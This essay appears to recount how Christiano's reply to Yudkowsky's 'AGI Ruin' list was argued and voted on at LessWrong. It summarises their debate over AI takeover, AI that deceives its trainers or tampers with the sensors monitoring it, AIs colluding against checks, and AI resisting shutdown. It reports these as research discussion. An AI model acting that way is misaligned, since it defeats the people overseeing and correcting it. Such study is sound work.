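# How Paul Christiano's 2022 Reply to "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" Was Received

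## What were Yudkowsky's list and Christiano's reply, and how do votes on LessWrong work?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. On 5 June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem, published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on LessWrong, the discussion forum he had founded. In 43 numbered points, he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking, was on course to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, another senior alignment researcher, replied on the forum on 19 June with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He accepted much of the danger but disputed much of Yudkowsky's certainty about it. Readers voted the reply almost as high as the list.

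### The two authors

Yudkowsky had, by his own count, spent twenty-one years on the problem. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment. From 2006 he wrote the Sequences, a near-daily series of essays on reasoning, which drew a large readership to LessWrong after he opened it in 2009. In the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019), Ruby, a member of the site's team, counts these essays among the site's philosophical foundations and notes that Yudkowsky set it up as MIRI's property. Many members first came to AI safety through his writing, so anyone who criticised him on LessWrong was addressing an audience he had done much to build.

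Christiano's standing came from technical work. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center. When Daniel Filan interviewed him that December for AXRP, a podcast on alignment research, Christiano worked at the center, advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

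Christiano took the danger seriously. He told Filan that failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. This was an average over all outcomes, including those in which alignment succeeds. If people handled alignment as badly as possible, he put the loss close to 100 per cent. His figures would fit a 10 to 20 per cent chance of losing nearly all of the future's value, or a larger chance of losing part of it.

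The two had argued in public before. Yudkowsky published a long critique of one of Christiano's training proposals in 2018, and in November 2021 MIRI released transcripts of an exchange between them about how abruptly AI would transform the world. Summarizing that dispute for Filan, Christiano guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete, and he thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month. Christiano based his estimate on the cost of running a given AI system, which halves in roughly a year. That matters little while AI does little of the world's work. Once AI systems can do the work of researchers and labourers, each halving is more like doubling the workforce, and he did not see enough bottlenecks to stop that from having massive effects quickly.

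They also imagined failure differently. Christiano compared it to a society with ten bad employees for every human, in which people understand less and less of what is happening and gradually lose control of the world. He expected open violence mainly if people tried hard to take control back. Yudkowsky wrote in the list that losing to a sufficiently capable AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dying within the same second.

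### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, two months before the list, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity's chances of survival were very poor, and proposed that people working on the problem think of themselves as helping humanity die with a little more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling a one-in-a-thousand chance added about as much dignity as doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance. In the last lines, he left readers to choose whether to take the post as an April Fool's joke.

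Some readers had hoped it was a joke, but Yudkowsky used the same vocabulary in June. He introduced the list by calling its publication "marginally more dignified" than publishing nothing, and closed it by saying that many better-prepared worlds would die too, but with more dignity than this one. The mood on the forum is harder to document. Posts that link to the list include a 7 June thread that invited "all dumb questions" about AGI safety and a 17 June essay called "In defense of flailing". By 7 June readers were also commenting on a post called "We will be around in 30 years". Titles are weak evidence of what a whole readership felt, but these suggest that people were anxious and were arguing about how anxious to be.

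### The list

Yudkowsky said that he had tried several times to write a well-organised account of the dangers and failed, and he called the result "a poorly organized list of individual rants". He set a low standard for success. He said he would accept an AGI that carried out one decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, without proof of safety or perfect values, but he thought existing techniques could not achieve even this. He did not call the problem impossible, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without one, he thought, they lacked the time and the freedom to fail and try again.

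The first nine points of the list explain why. The first unaligned system to operate at a dangerous level kills everyone, so nobody learns from the mistake. Time is also limited, because the chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. Yudkowsky wrote that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. It therefore doesn't help if a careful developer builds only weak, safe AI, because a careless one will still build a dangerous system. He concluded that someone must use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act", a single step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the processors on which AI runs. He said he did not advocate this and used it to convey roughly how powerful the system would have to be.

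Points 10 to 36 give the technical reasons for expecting such a system to turn on its makers. Developers can train an AI only where its errors are survivable, yet its good behaviour has to carry over to situations where they are not. Yudkowsky expected that it would not carry over, and his main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection optimised people for leaving descendants, but once people became clever enough, they invented contraception. He argued that training a system hard towards a goal need not give it that goal. He expected its skills to carry over, because false beliefs cause failures in any situation, but saw nothing comparable to correct a goal that fits the training cases and diverges elsewhere. He also saw no way for developers to check a system's goals. They cannot read a neural network's internal workings well enough to tell whether it is plotting, and if they train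 it against a detector of bad thoughts, they partly train it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. He also thought it unnatural for a capable system to be "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down, since almost any goal is easier to reach while one is still running. MIRI had looked for a formula for an agent that would accept shutdown, but had not found one.

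Yudkowsky qualified some of this. He called fast gains in capability likely, and granted that some of his analysis was certainly mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". He hedged very little on the main points. He wrote that no weak and safe system could perform a pivotal act, and that anybody who thought he was demanding a stricter kind of alignment than he was had "failed at reading comprehension".

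Yudkowsky was harshest about his own field, in the last seven points. He wrote that AI safety did not appear to be "remotely productive" on its lethal problems. He said almost everyone in it had gone there to work on questions where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He also said that no organisation had a plan he couldn't fault at a glance, and that most had no plan at all because he had not found the time to yell at them personally. Some of this harshness came from exhaustion as well as contempt. He described himself as a tired man with health problems who had tried very hard to replace himself and failed.

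Point 41 bears most directly on how readers would treat a critic. Yudkowsky wrote that reading the list could not make anyone a core alignment researcher, and that to be his peer, a person had to be able to write it from scratch, without prompting. Apparently nobody had written it, although he had spent the previous five years or so on other things, and he took this as a sign that humanity had only one person who could. He allowed that others might have the knowledge but be unable to write it up clearly, though he was not hopeful that this was true. He added that finding and fixing the document's flaws took the same ability as writing it.

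This inference is weak, since people leave documents unwritten for many reasons besides being unable to write them. But it made replying harder, because critics now had to show that they were competent as well as defend their objections. Christiano could do that more easily than most.

### How karma works

LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the sum of those votes is the item's karma. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this". A reader clicks once for an ordinary vote or holds the button down for a strong one, and the number of points it adds or subtracts depends on the reader's own karma, which is the sum of the karma on everything that person has posted. The LessWrong page *vote strength* gives the scale, of which these are some of the steps:

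| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

These weights are from late 2025. Ordinary votes have been capped at two points since February 2020, as a reader noted in a comment on the FAQ, so the cap applied to both posts. Strong votes have counted for more from users with more karma since 2018, though some of the exact values may have been different in 2022. On the scale above, 100 points could come from ordinary votes by 100 newcomers or 50 established users, or from strong votes by ten users with 25,000 karma each. Readers can hover over a score to see how many votes were cast.

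Since *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), posts have also started with a strong upvote from their author, and comments with an ordinary one. This gives a well-known author a head start of several points, which is trivial for a post that ends up with hundreds.

LessWrong's team deliberately gives established users' votes more weight. In a discussion titled *weighted voting delenda est*, one defender of the practice wanted people who had proved themselves to have more say than most of the internet, but conceded that this was a bet on the health of the existing culture. The totals for the two June 2022 posts therefore lean towards the judgement of long-standing members, many of whom had come to the site because of Yudkowsky. Votes from passing outsiders are unlikely to explain a high score for a post that contradicted him.

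Karma is a sum, not an average, so a post that twice as many people open can earn twice the points without being any better. The front page adds to this effect by ranking posts on both recency and karma, which keeps popular posts visible for longer. Some voters instead try to move an item toward the score they think it should have. A commenter on the 2018 update said that if two comments both deserved about 10 points and one had 18, they might strongly downvote that one and ignore the other. Such voting would hold down high totals somewhat, but nobody can tell from a total how many people vote this way.

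### The Alignment Forum, curation and the annual review

The Alignment Forum is a companion site to LessWrong for researchers, run by the same team. Its posts appear automatically on LessWrong and have a vote total for each site. All votes count toward the LessWrong total, but only votes from users with voting rights on the Alignment Forum also count toward that site's total. Because membership is restricted, the Alignment Forum total is a rough measure of opinion among people closer to the research.

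Moderators curate an average of three posts a week that they consider especially well written, insightful or otherwise important. They display these posts prominently and send them to a mailing list. Ruby reports that the list had over 30,000 subscribers by January 2025 and that typically more than half opened the email, though the list may have been smaller in 2022. Curation reflects the judgement of a few people, but it also affects karma because it brings new readers who then vote.

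In the annual review, which comes much later, users look back at a year's posts and vote on which have proved valuable. *Weighted voting delenda est* says the team created the review because people chase short-term rewards such as karma. The results do not simply follow karma. After an early round, the team published the top 40 posts as a set of books. For posts from 2022, the review phase was under way in December 2023 and the results appeared on 2 February 2024, about twenty months after the list. The excitement of June 2022 had had time to fade by then, though voters still knew who had written each post.

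### Approval and agreement

LessWrong readers can now vote separately on whether they approve of a comment and whether they agree with it. Agreement votes do not affect karma. The LessWrong team experimented with voting in its *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022) and tried the two-part system on some threads. It announced the system for all new comment threads on 24 June 2022, five days after Christiano's reply and nearly three weeks after the list.

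The change applied only to comments, so the karma of the list and of the reply, which are both posts, combines approval and agreement. Officially, an upvote means wanting more of something, but not everyone voted that way. One user, who disliked the new system, said that an upvote had previously stood for roughly the product of how glad they were that someone had written a comment and how much they agreed with it. An upvote on Christiano's reply could therefore come from a reader who agreed with every line, or from one who thought him mostly wrong but was relieved that somebody of his experience had answered Yudkowsky.

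## What did Christiano say, and was his tone measured?

Christiano divided *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) into 19 agreements, 27 disagreements and a short closing section on how Yudkowsky reasons. He warned at the top that he had written it in the same rambling style as Yudkowsky's list and had not tried to cover everything. He labeled the disagreements "Mostly stated without argument", a fair description, since many of them give a claim of Yudkowsky's, Christiano's contrary view and a reason or two. Readers could learn what an experienced researcher believed, but often had to look elsewhere for why. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, later commented on the post that just stating one's beliefs in a post can be useful even without much justification.

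### The agreements

Taken alone, the agreements in Christiano's reply sound pessimistic. He wrote that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this is much more likely than humanity killing itself off with destructive physical technologies. He thought it could well happen as an abrupt coup, and that keeping AI out of weapons would delay such a coup by less than a year. He expected AI systems to become far more capable than people, and probably to meet no strong technical obstacle around the human level. He thought AI would take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition, with a real chance that it would take only months.

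He was no more hopeful about politics. He wrote that people might not agree that AI was dangerous until it already posed a serious risk every year, and that even if they did agree, they might respond in a totally unproductive way. A ban on building powerful AI would need a kind of coordination that states have often failed to achieve, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, but after COVID he was less confident.

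Christiano also shared some of Yudkowsky's low opinion of the field. He thought many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards tractable problems. Scientists usually pick problems that are just within reach or barely beyond it, he said, but people took up alignment because it was important, and nobody had made sure it could be solved. He thought no existing plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of revision. He even recommended that people in a bad position try to maximise the log odds of success, the measure Yudkowsky had used for dignity in April.

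Three of the agreements are technical. Christiano thought there was probably no reward function (a rule that scores an AI's behaviour during training) that developers could build and would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as it could. He agreed that training an AI to maximise reward does not generally make it want reward. Once a system is capable enough, almost any goal would lead it to score well in training, because scoring well is how it keeps its influence, so developers could learn little about its goals from its good behaviour there. He also agreed that an AI learns an accurate model of the world more reliably than it learns to be nice. An AI trained on examples of kindness would still tend to end up predicting whatever process produced the examples. He thereby accepted a large part of Yudkowsky's argument that skills carry over to new situations better than good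 intentions do.

The two men therefore disagreed on how much people can do about a danger they both considered real, and on how sure anyone can be that people will fail.

### Learning before the critical try

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, with the first dangerous system. But he thought Yudkowsky often went from this to a much stronger claim, that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Solving a scientific problem without learning that way would be incredibly hard, but Christiano denied that alignment researchers had to. He said they already had small models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they could not yet answer, and standards they could not yet meet in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. They could work on all of these, and fail,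 without killing anyone.

Experiments would not, however, force anyone to solve alignment. An engineer whose bridges fall down has to find out why before selling more, whereas a company can probably build valuable AI products and push ahead to AGI without solving it. Christiano concluded that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

Yudkowsky also argued that many alignment problems would not show up in advance. His example was an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers, which would hide its other problems. Christiano answered that researchers could study this kind of deception before it became dangerous. He added that it had little effect on the overall odds, because people die if they fail to solve deception and can study the problems it was hiding if they succeed. This is a good reply provided that they have time to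 study those problems after solving deception, which depends on how smoothly AI improves.

### Gradual progress and self-improvement

Yudkowsky expected sharp gains in capability. He often described an AI that easily builds nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules) and uses it to overpower everyone at once. Christiano thought this would happen if somebody magically received an extraordinarily powerful AI and then failed to align it. But he expected weaker systems to come first. By the time an AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, he thought, others would already have killed people in "more boring ways" or radically advanced human research. He wrote that the "cinematic universe" of Yudkowsky's stories did not seem to hold together.

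Christiano thought training would prevent the earlier systems from hiding their abilities and waiting for a better moment. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to improve its score, would weed out systems that held back. Before any AI could develop nanotechnology, people would have seen others do something slightly less impressive. This fits his earlier concession about training, because an AI with hidden goals would have good reason to score well, which would reveal its abilities even while it concealed its aims.

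He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Yudkowsky appeared to expect AI systems to improve themselves extremely fast before they could make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment research. Christiano found this mostly unjustified. He expected AI to improve AI much as people do, through ordinary research and development, and to get gradually better at it without crossing any special threshold. Systems that could double the pace of AI research should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly, and weaker ones would already be suggesting ideas and spotting problems in them. He conceded that the problem would remain, since it is not obvious that AI will solve alignment if people cannot. He concluded that rapid self-improvement need not outpace safety work, because AI would speed up both. This depends on AI being about as useful for alignment as for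 making AI more powerful, and he gave little argument for that.

Yudkowsky also worried about the leap from safe training to dangerous levels of intelligence. Christiano saw no foreseeable way of building AI that would require so big a leap, and he expected developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually rose. He also didn't expect them to train an AI on millions of small, safe tasks and then have it build nanotechnology, a plan Yudkowsky had dismissed. He thought early systems would more likely combine skills learned on small tasks within large collaborative projects that would, at first, involve many people.

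Christiano also expected very fast change, possibly within months, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether progress would be continuous than about its speed. He called Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds much less plausible than those about pace. If progress is fast but continuous, developers can test each system before they build a slightly stronger one, though they might not have long to do it.

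### What training produces

Christiano thought Yudkowsky's comparison between AI training and human evolution was weak because developers can deliberately shape training, unlike natural selection. He suggested animal breeding as a better comparison. If people were bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thought they would quite likely have both qualities across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran the breeding at every stage, he thought it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

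He offered this as a more tentative conclusion, not as proof that alignment would work. Even in his version, the breeding eventually stops working, but if that happens late enough, people could get a great deal of trustworthy help first.

Yudkowsky was also fairly confident that AI systems would be alien and would understand many things about the world that people do not. Christiano thought this was very unclear. He thought an AI might learn much of how to think by predicting people, and might build its scientific knowledge through reasoning that a human scientist could recognise. He also argued that AI systems run fast and cheaply, so they could transform the world well before they needed superhuman understanding of it. He originally added that they would make human contributions to alignment obsolete by then, but retracted this when a commenter objected that it set too high a bar.

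Yudkowsky doubted that developers could make a powerful system by training it to imitate human thoughts, because so much of that thinking is hidden. Christiano found this fairly plausible, but he thought the previous five years of progress in language models were significant evidence against it. That evidence left him at roughly 50-50 on whether such imitation would be economically competitive by the time AI transformed the world.

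### Pivotal acts

Christiano called Yudkowsky's idea of a single, decisive pivotal act "misguided". He thought aligned systems could greatly reduce the danger through many contributions, none of them decisive. For example, they could advance alignment research or convincingly demonstrate the risk. They could also use up what he called "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI might use to grow explosively. He complained that the search for a single decisive act gave people an unrealistic picture of the future and of what AI companies should do.

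He also had political objections. In many of the pivotal acts Yudkowsky discussed, an AI company would gain overwhelming hard power and use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano pointed out that the same power would let the company dictate a new world order, and that states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be to take over the world in secret, how strongly governments would respond, and how toxic such a plan was.

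Christiano granted that restricting computers through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave survival. The comparison is rough, because such restrictions would buy time without guaranteeing survival. Still, it makes Yudkowsky's preference for the technical route hard to defend, since he expected that route to fail almost every time. Christiano argued that preferring it required extreme confidence about the details of policy. He allowed that someone who knew much more about government than he did might have grounds for such confidence, but Yudkowsky did not seem to him to have that knowledge.

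### Checking an AI's work

Yudkowsky seemed to argue that people could not verify a pivotal act that an AI proposed, even if the proposal was alignment research. Christiano replied that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. People can often follow a proof they could never have found. If the same is true of alignment research, they can take ideas from an AI they do not fully trust, keeping the good ones and throwing out the bad.

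His own research suggests limits to this claim. In a footnote to the reply, he listed ten difficulties from an Alignment Research Center report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. In one, an AI tampers with the sensors that monitor it, and people could not recognise the tampering even if they examined the proposed action for a very long time. In another, a bad action has no consequences that people can understand until many years later. Christiano could consistently make the claim and accept that checking is very hard in these cases, because people may be able to judge a written research proposal without being able to judge what a smarter system does in the world. He did not draw that distinction in the disagreement itself, and without it the claim sounds stronger than his research supports.

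The two also disagreed about using AI systems to check each other. Yudkowsky expected capable systems to cooperate against the people who had set them up as checks. Christiano replied that realistic proposals mostly do not rely on the systems' incentives, and that developers can instead use gradient descent to search for an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. He argued that Yudkowsky needed to show both that the systems would cooperate and that training them this way would not produce working checks. He accused Yudkowsky of jumping back and forth between these claims, which hid the fact that his position fails if either is false. Christiano added that he might have misunderstood Yudkowsky here, and that Yudkowsky might have been answering random people on the internet.

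Yudkowsky also seemed to think that an AI capable of a pivotal act would be very good at manipulating people, which would make debates between AIs pointless. Christiano saw no strong reason for persuasion to come before research ability. He expected developers to train and equip their systems mainly for research. Many systems would also work on research together, while an AI trying to win a debate would often be on its own. He also guessed, "very weakly", that AI's advantage over people would be in research, since research is so unlike anything human minds are adapted to.

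### Yudkowsky's confidence and his record

Several of the disagreements concern how Yudkowsky reached his conclusions. The list contains a long argument about whether an AI's behaviour would carry over from training to new situations. Christiano thought many of its points were roughly right, but that the reasoning was "way too sloppy" to support a conclusion several steps later. Small doubts add up, since five independent steps that are each 80 per cent likely to hold will all hold only about a third of the time. Christiano wrote that researchers could learn a lot about the question in advance but mostly did not know the answer yet.

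He also questioned how much Yudkowsky could infer from his own failures. Christiano did not think MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility was much evidence that corrigibility was unworkable. Society had put very little effort into alignment, and he thought MIRI would probably not make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He thought people mostly did not know how hard alignment was.

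Yudkowsky often argued against a line of research by finding a fault in some version of it. Christiano thought this was not enough to show that the research was hopeless. A critic would have to show that no version will work, including those not yet invented, or at the very least address the strongest existing proposals, which he said Yudkowsky had not done. He also thought that Yudkowsky, who readily allowed that a future AI might find some unforeseen way to cause trouble, should allow future people more of the same ingenuity. This is one of the better arguments in the reply, because it applies to many of the list's technical points at once. It undermines near-certainty that every project will fail, though it gives no reason to think that any particular one will succeed.

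Christiano called Yudkowsky "unreasonably pessimistic" about interpretability, for example, and mostly ignorant of the current state of the field. He agreed that the problem was hard and that many people were too optimistic, and said he might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had made the same claims with moderate confidence. He also noted that there is more than one way for things to go well, just as there is for them to go badly. His own research dealt with cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he thought much of humanity's chance of survival came from easier cases.

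Christiano cited two of Yudkowsky's past predictions, the ones he knew of and thought most relevant to how science works. Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and he had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Two predictions chosen by an opponent are weak evidence about anyone's general judgement, but the second bears directly on AI, because a large industry gives outsiders more warning than a small group would.

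Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky had made so few predictions that could be checked. He said Yudkowsky often identified something important in the long run and then asserted, without evidence, that it would matter soon. One example was the idea that AI systems would cooperate by reading each other's code. Christiano expected early systems to be too messy for that and to have to judge each other by behaviour, as people do. Many of Yudkowsky's predictions apply only at some later stage, so present events cannot count against them, and Christiano called his track record "impossible to assess". Elsewhere he wrote that if Yudkowsky had been making concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have lost many of them to people like Christiano. This was a guess, and Christiano offered no scores for his own predictions to support it.

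### Whether others should have written the list

In his last disagreement, Christiano rejected Yudkowsky's claim that no one else could have written such a document. He thought the list was mostly rhetoric or teaching, and saw no reason why other researchers should have made writing it a priority. He also thought that which ideas it treated as important depended largely on Yudkowsky's own interests. In his view, the work mainly involved collecting points that people had made before and "ranting about them", so it reflected more on Yudkowsky as a writer than on anyone else's ability.

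Christiano also said in the reply that the ELK report described at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. About half overlapped with Yudkowsky's, and Christiano thought the other half were, if anything, more important because they affected more realistic plans. He wrote out ten of them from memory. For example, an AI trained to predict human judgements eventually learns to reproduce people's mistakes instead of the intended behaviour. Removing every mistake from the training data would not be enough, because a system that already has a model of a human can reuse it to predict what a person would say.

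Citing his own center's report answered Yudkowsky's test of competence more directly than complaining about the test would have. Readers could look up the report and compare it with the list. But Christiano was judging his own center's work when he called the difficulties in the report equally severe. Few other critics of the list had a comparable report to cite.

Christiano did not think that surviving worlds would have a plan in the sense Yudkowsky wanted, and he saw no particular reason to defer to Yudkowsky about this. He also said that the list did not meaningfully address the most serious hopes for solving alignment. He allowed that it might not have been meant to, but thought the omission mattered a great deal to anyone using the list to estimate the chance of doom.

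### "My take on Eliezer's takes"

In the closing section, Christiano turned from individual claims to Yudkowsky's way of arguing. He wrote that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations with fairly clear arguments behind them, but then asserts things much stronger than the arguments support. Because Yudkowsky offered little new evidence, the dispute had to depend on reasoning, and Christiano thought much of that reasoning had never been written down publicly where others could examine it. He was not sure Yudkowsky had the energy to write it down, and he suggested that people who considered Yudkowsky's position important should learn the arguments well enough to do so themselves.

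Christiano was blunter about how Yudkowsky dealt with opponents. He said that people with Yudkowsky's views had not engaged very productively with those who disagreed, and had often made engagement hard. He thought that anyone who looked closely at the key points would quickly reach details that Yudkowsky could not easily defend to a smart, neutral audience. He also doubted that Yudkowsky could pass an "ideological Turing test", which requires describing an opponent's view so well that its supporters would think one of them had written the description.

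In his reply, Christiano argued that if twenty years of experience had given Yudkowsky good intuitions, as Yudkowsky might claim, he should be able to predict future events better than people who lack those intuitions. Christiano offered to make predictions on any questions Yudkowsky chose, or to supply some questions himself, and expected that Yudkowsky would "probably slightly underperform" him. If Yudkowsky's intuitions didn't lead to better predictions, Christiano argued, readers should doubt that Yudkowsky had learned so much in the last twenty years.

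Christiano accepted that intuition has some value. A mathematician can develop a good sense of which theorems are true by proving many similar ones, without any empirical data. But when two experienced mathematicians have conflicting intuitions about a theorem, they settle the matter with a proof. Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to do the equivalent by setting out his arguments. He said Yudkowsky had no record of technical achievements or good everyday predictions that would let people take his intuitions on trust. This was "OK", Christiano said, but it left Yudkowsky with only predictions or more careful arguments to rely on.

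### Was the tone measured?

Readers have commonly called the reply measured, a description that fits what Christiano wrote about AI better than what he wrote about Yudkowsky. He states the 19 agreements as his own views about AI, governments or research, and doesn't name Yudkowsky in any of them. In 23 of the 27 disagreements, he uses Yudkowsky's first name, often as the subject of a verb such as "equivocates" or "dismisses".

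Christiano's wording becomes harsher when the subject changes. He calls Yudkowsky or his claims "wildly overconfident" twice and "clearly overconfident" three times, and he uses "sloppy" three times in a single disagreement. He also questions Yudkowsky's research experience and understanding of the history of science. Read on their own, these passages would hardly seem gentle, and in the comments Christiano admitted to a "frequent snarky tone".

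"Ranting" is milder in context than it looks, because Yudkowsky had introduced *AGI Ruin* as a collection of rants. Sympathetic readers also had trouble with its form. One wrote *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a reorganised version, because he found the original longer and less organised than he would have liked. Christiano had also admitted that his own post was rambling.

Christiano was careful about how much he claimed. In three of the disagreements he calls a position of Yudkowsky's probably wrong and clearly overconfident. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of a claim that deserves 60 per cent confidence is overconfident even if the claim turns out to be true, so Christiano could be sure that Yudkowsky had overstated his case while remaining unsure who was right. He also granted points to Yudkowsky while criticising him, and said that Yudkowsky seemed a good person to push the discussion of generalisation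 forward. The reply is measured in that Christiano states how strongly he holds his views and seldom claims certainty about the future of AI, though whether it is polite is a separate question.

Readers also came to the reply after reading the list, in which Yudkowsky had told almost everyone in AI safety that they were working on the wrong things. One commenter said they found Yudkowsky's posts insulting. Christiano's sharpest remarks were about Yudkowsky and, occasionally, MIRI, so most alignment researchers could read the reply without feeling attacked. This may have made it seem more courteous than it was.

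Alyssa Vance called the reply fantastic and agreed with most of it, but she noticed less urgency in it than in Yudkowsky's writing. She felt that his tone conveyed that everyone would probably die and that people were not taking this seriously. More measured or academic writing did not give her that feeling, even when its author agreed with him in principle. She thought the urgent tone could shake people awake but could also cause panic or despair, and she guessed that it was doing good on balance.

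Christiano agreed with her that Yudkowsky had achieved rhetorical and teaching effects that Christiano himself had not. He also agreed that the danger called for urgency, though he put the chance of people losing control at about 20 per cent, far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. He explained that he had opened with the agreements partly so that nobody would think he was arguing that everything was fine, which a reader could easily have concluded from 27 objections to a prediction of doom.

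On the day the reply appeared, somebody posted a link to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. One commenter there concluded that Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed more than the commenter had previously thought, and that the two were at least discussing the problem in the same terms. The poster agreed with Christiano more than with anything else they had read on the subject. They thought he lacked Yudkowsky's "rhetorical oomph", which they valued for drawing attention to the problem. They were a little sad that the piece that drew the most attention did not seem to be the one closest to the truth.

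## How did readers vote and comment on the reply?

### The vote totals

By May 2025 the list had 905 karma points and the reply 887, the two highest totals for LessWrong posts from 2022. The third-highest post was 213 points behind the reply. In a later count, the list had 921 points and the reply 897.

The two posts differ much more in how many comments they drew. These are the May 2025 figures for the top five posts of 2022, together with Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" announcement:

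| Post | Rank | Points | Comments | Points per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list | 1 | 905 | 701 | 1.3 |
| The reply | 2 | 887 | 220 | 4.0 |
| "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like" | 3 | 674 | 138 | 4.9 |
| "Simulators" | 4 | 606 | 162 | 3.7 |
| "Let's think about slowing down AI" | 5 | 549 | 182 | 3.0 |
| "Death with Dignity" | 26 | 338 | 545 | 0.6 |

The list drew more than three times as many comments as the reply, with nearly the same karma. The reply's ratio of comments to karma is ordinary for a popular post, while the ratios for Yudkowsky's two posts are unusual. A few people arguing at length can raise a comment count, so it is a better measure of how much a post was disputed than of how many people read it. Readers seem to have found more to argue with in the list.

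Readers could vote for both posts, so the 18-point karma gap does not mean that Christiano lost a head-to-head vote. The totals don't show whether the two posts drew mostly the same voters. If they did, most of those who valued the list also valued the criticism of it. If not, LessWrong had two camps of similar strength.

Neither author usually scored this high. On 30 May, six days before the list, Yudkowsky published a post on what an adequate AGI project would look like. It had 309 points by May 2025, about a third of the list's total. In one count from about December 2022, the reply had 777 points, while an earlier post in which Christiano described his research methodology had 148. Other alignment posts from the same weeks did well but scored lower. One from 15 June had 282 points by May 2025, and one from 21 June had 361. A well-known name and a month of intense interest in AI were evidently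 not enough to bring a post close to 900 points. The direct dispute between the list and the reply about whether humanity was doomed may account for much of the difference.

The Alignment Forum's page for *AGI Ruin* shows a score of 147. This is presumably the site's own, smaller total rather than a sign that researchers disliked the list.

### How quickly the votes came, and when moderators promoted the posts

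The reply received most of its karma and comments in its first six months. By the end of that period it had 777 points, roughly seven-eighths of its May 2025 total if both counts weight votes the same way, and 205 of its eventual 220 comments.

Moderators curated both posts, and they seem to have chosen the reply very quickly. LessWrong publishes a podcast with audio versions of the posts in its curated newsletter. The list's episode is dated 20 June 2022, fifteen days after Yudkowsky published the post, and the reply's is dated 22 June, three days after Christiano published his. Episode dates are not curation dates, and the podcast put out five episodes from 20 to 22 June, which looks like a backlog. But if each episode followed the newsletter, the moderators picked the reply within three days. Ten other posts that ranked high for 2022 appeared on the podcast that summer, between four days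 and seven weeks after publication.

Curation probably brought the reply many readers while they were still arguing about the list, which must account for some of its karma. Curation does less to explain why the two posts ended with such similar karma, since the list was curated too.

The moderator who curated the reply explained the decision in a comment. The list had received an immense amount of attention, "rightly so given the content", but Yudkowsky's views did not reflect a consensus, and the moderator thought it would be sad if only one set of views got all the attention. The moderator also noted that these questions affected how people spent the enormous resources going into AI safety. So the reply was promoted partly because it presented the other side of an argument that the whole forum was following.

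Some readers explained why they valued the reply. One had only skimmed Yudkowsky's list but read all of the reply in one sitting, and compared it to a review of a book they had not read. Another said it put into words several of their vague doubts about the list, especially about interpretability and sudden jumps in AI progress. A third found it most useful to see where Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed.

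When Christiano said in the comments that he put the risk of losing control at about 20 per cent, one reader thanked him for giving a number and said they felt much better. They would have guessed anything from 30 to 90 per cent, and had talked to several people who were "pretty down" after Yudkowsky's recent posts. Another reader, who had no expertise in the field, found Christiano's account more convincing than Yudkowsky's, but suspected that this might be because of his choice of words and level of detail. They concluded that people like them should learn much more before basing important life decisions on either post. Votes from such readers are weak evidence of which author was right.

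### Should Yudkowsky have been able to explain himself?

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who had debated Yudkowsky at length the year before, strongly endorsed many of Christiano's points. He also thought Yudkowsky would not have found his ideas so hard to explain if he understood them well enough to justify his confidence.

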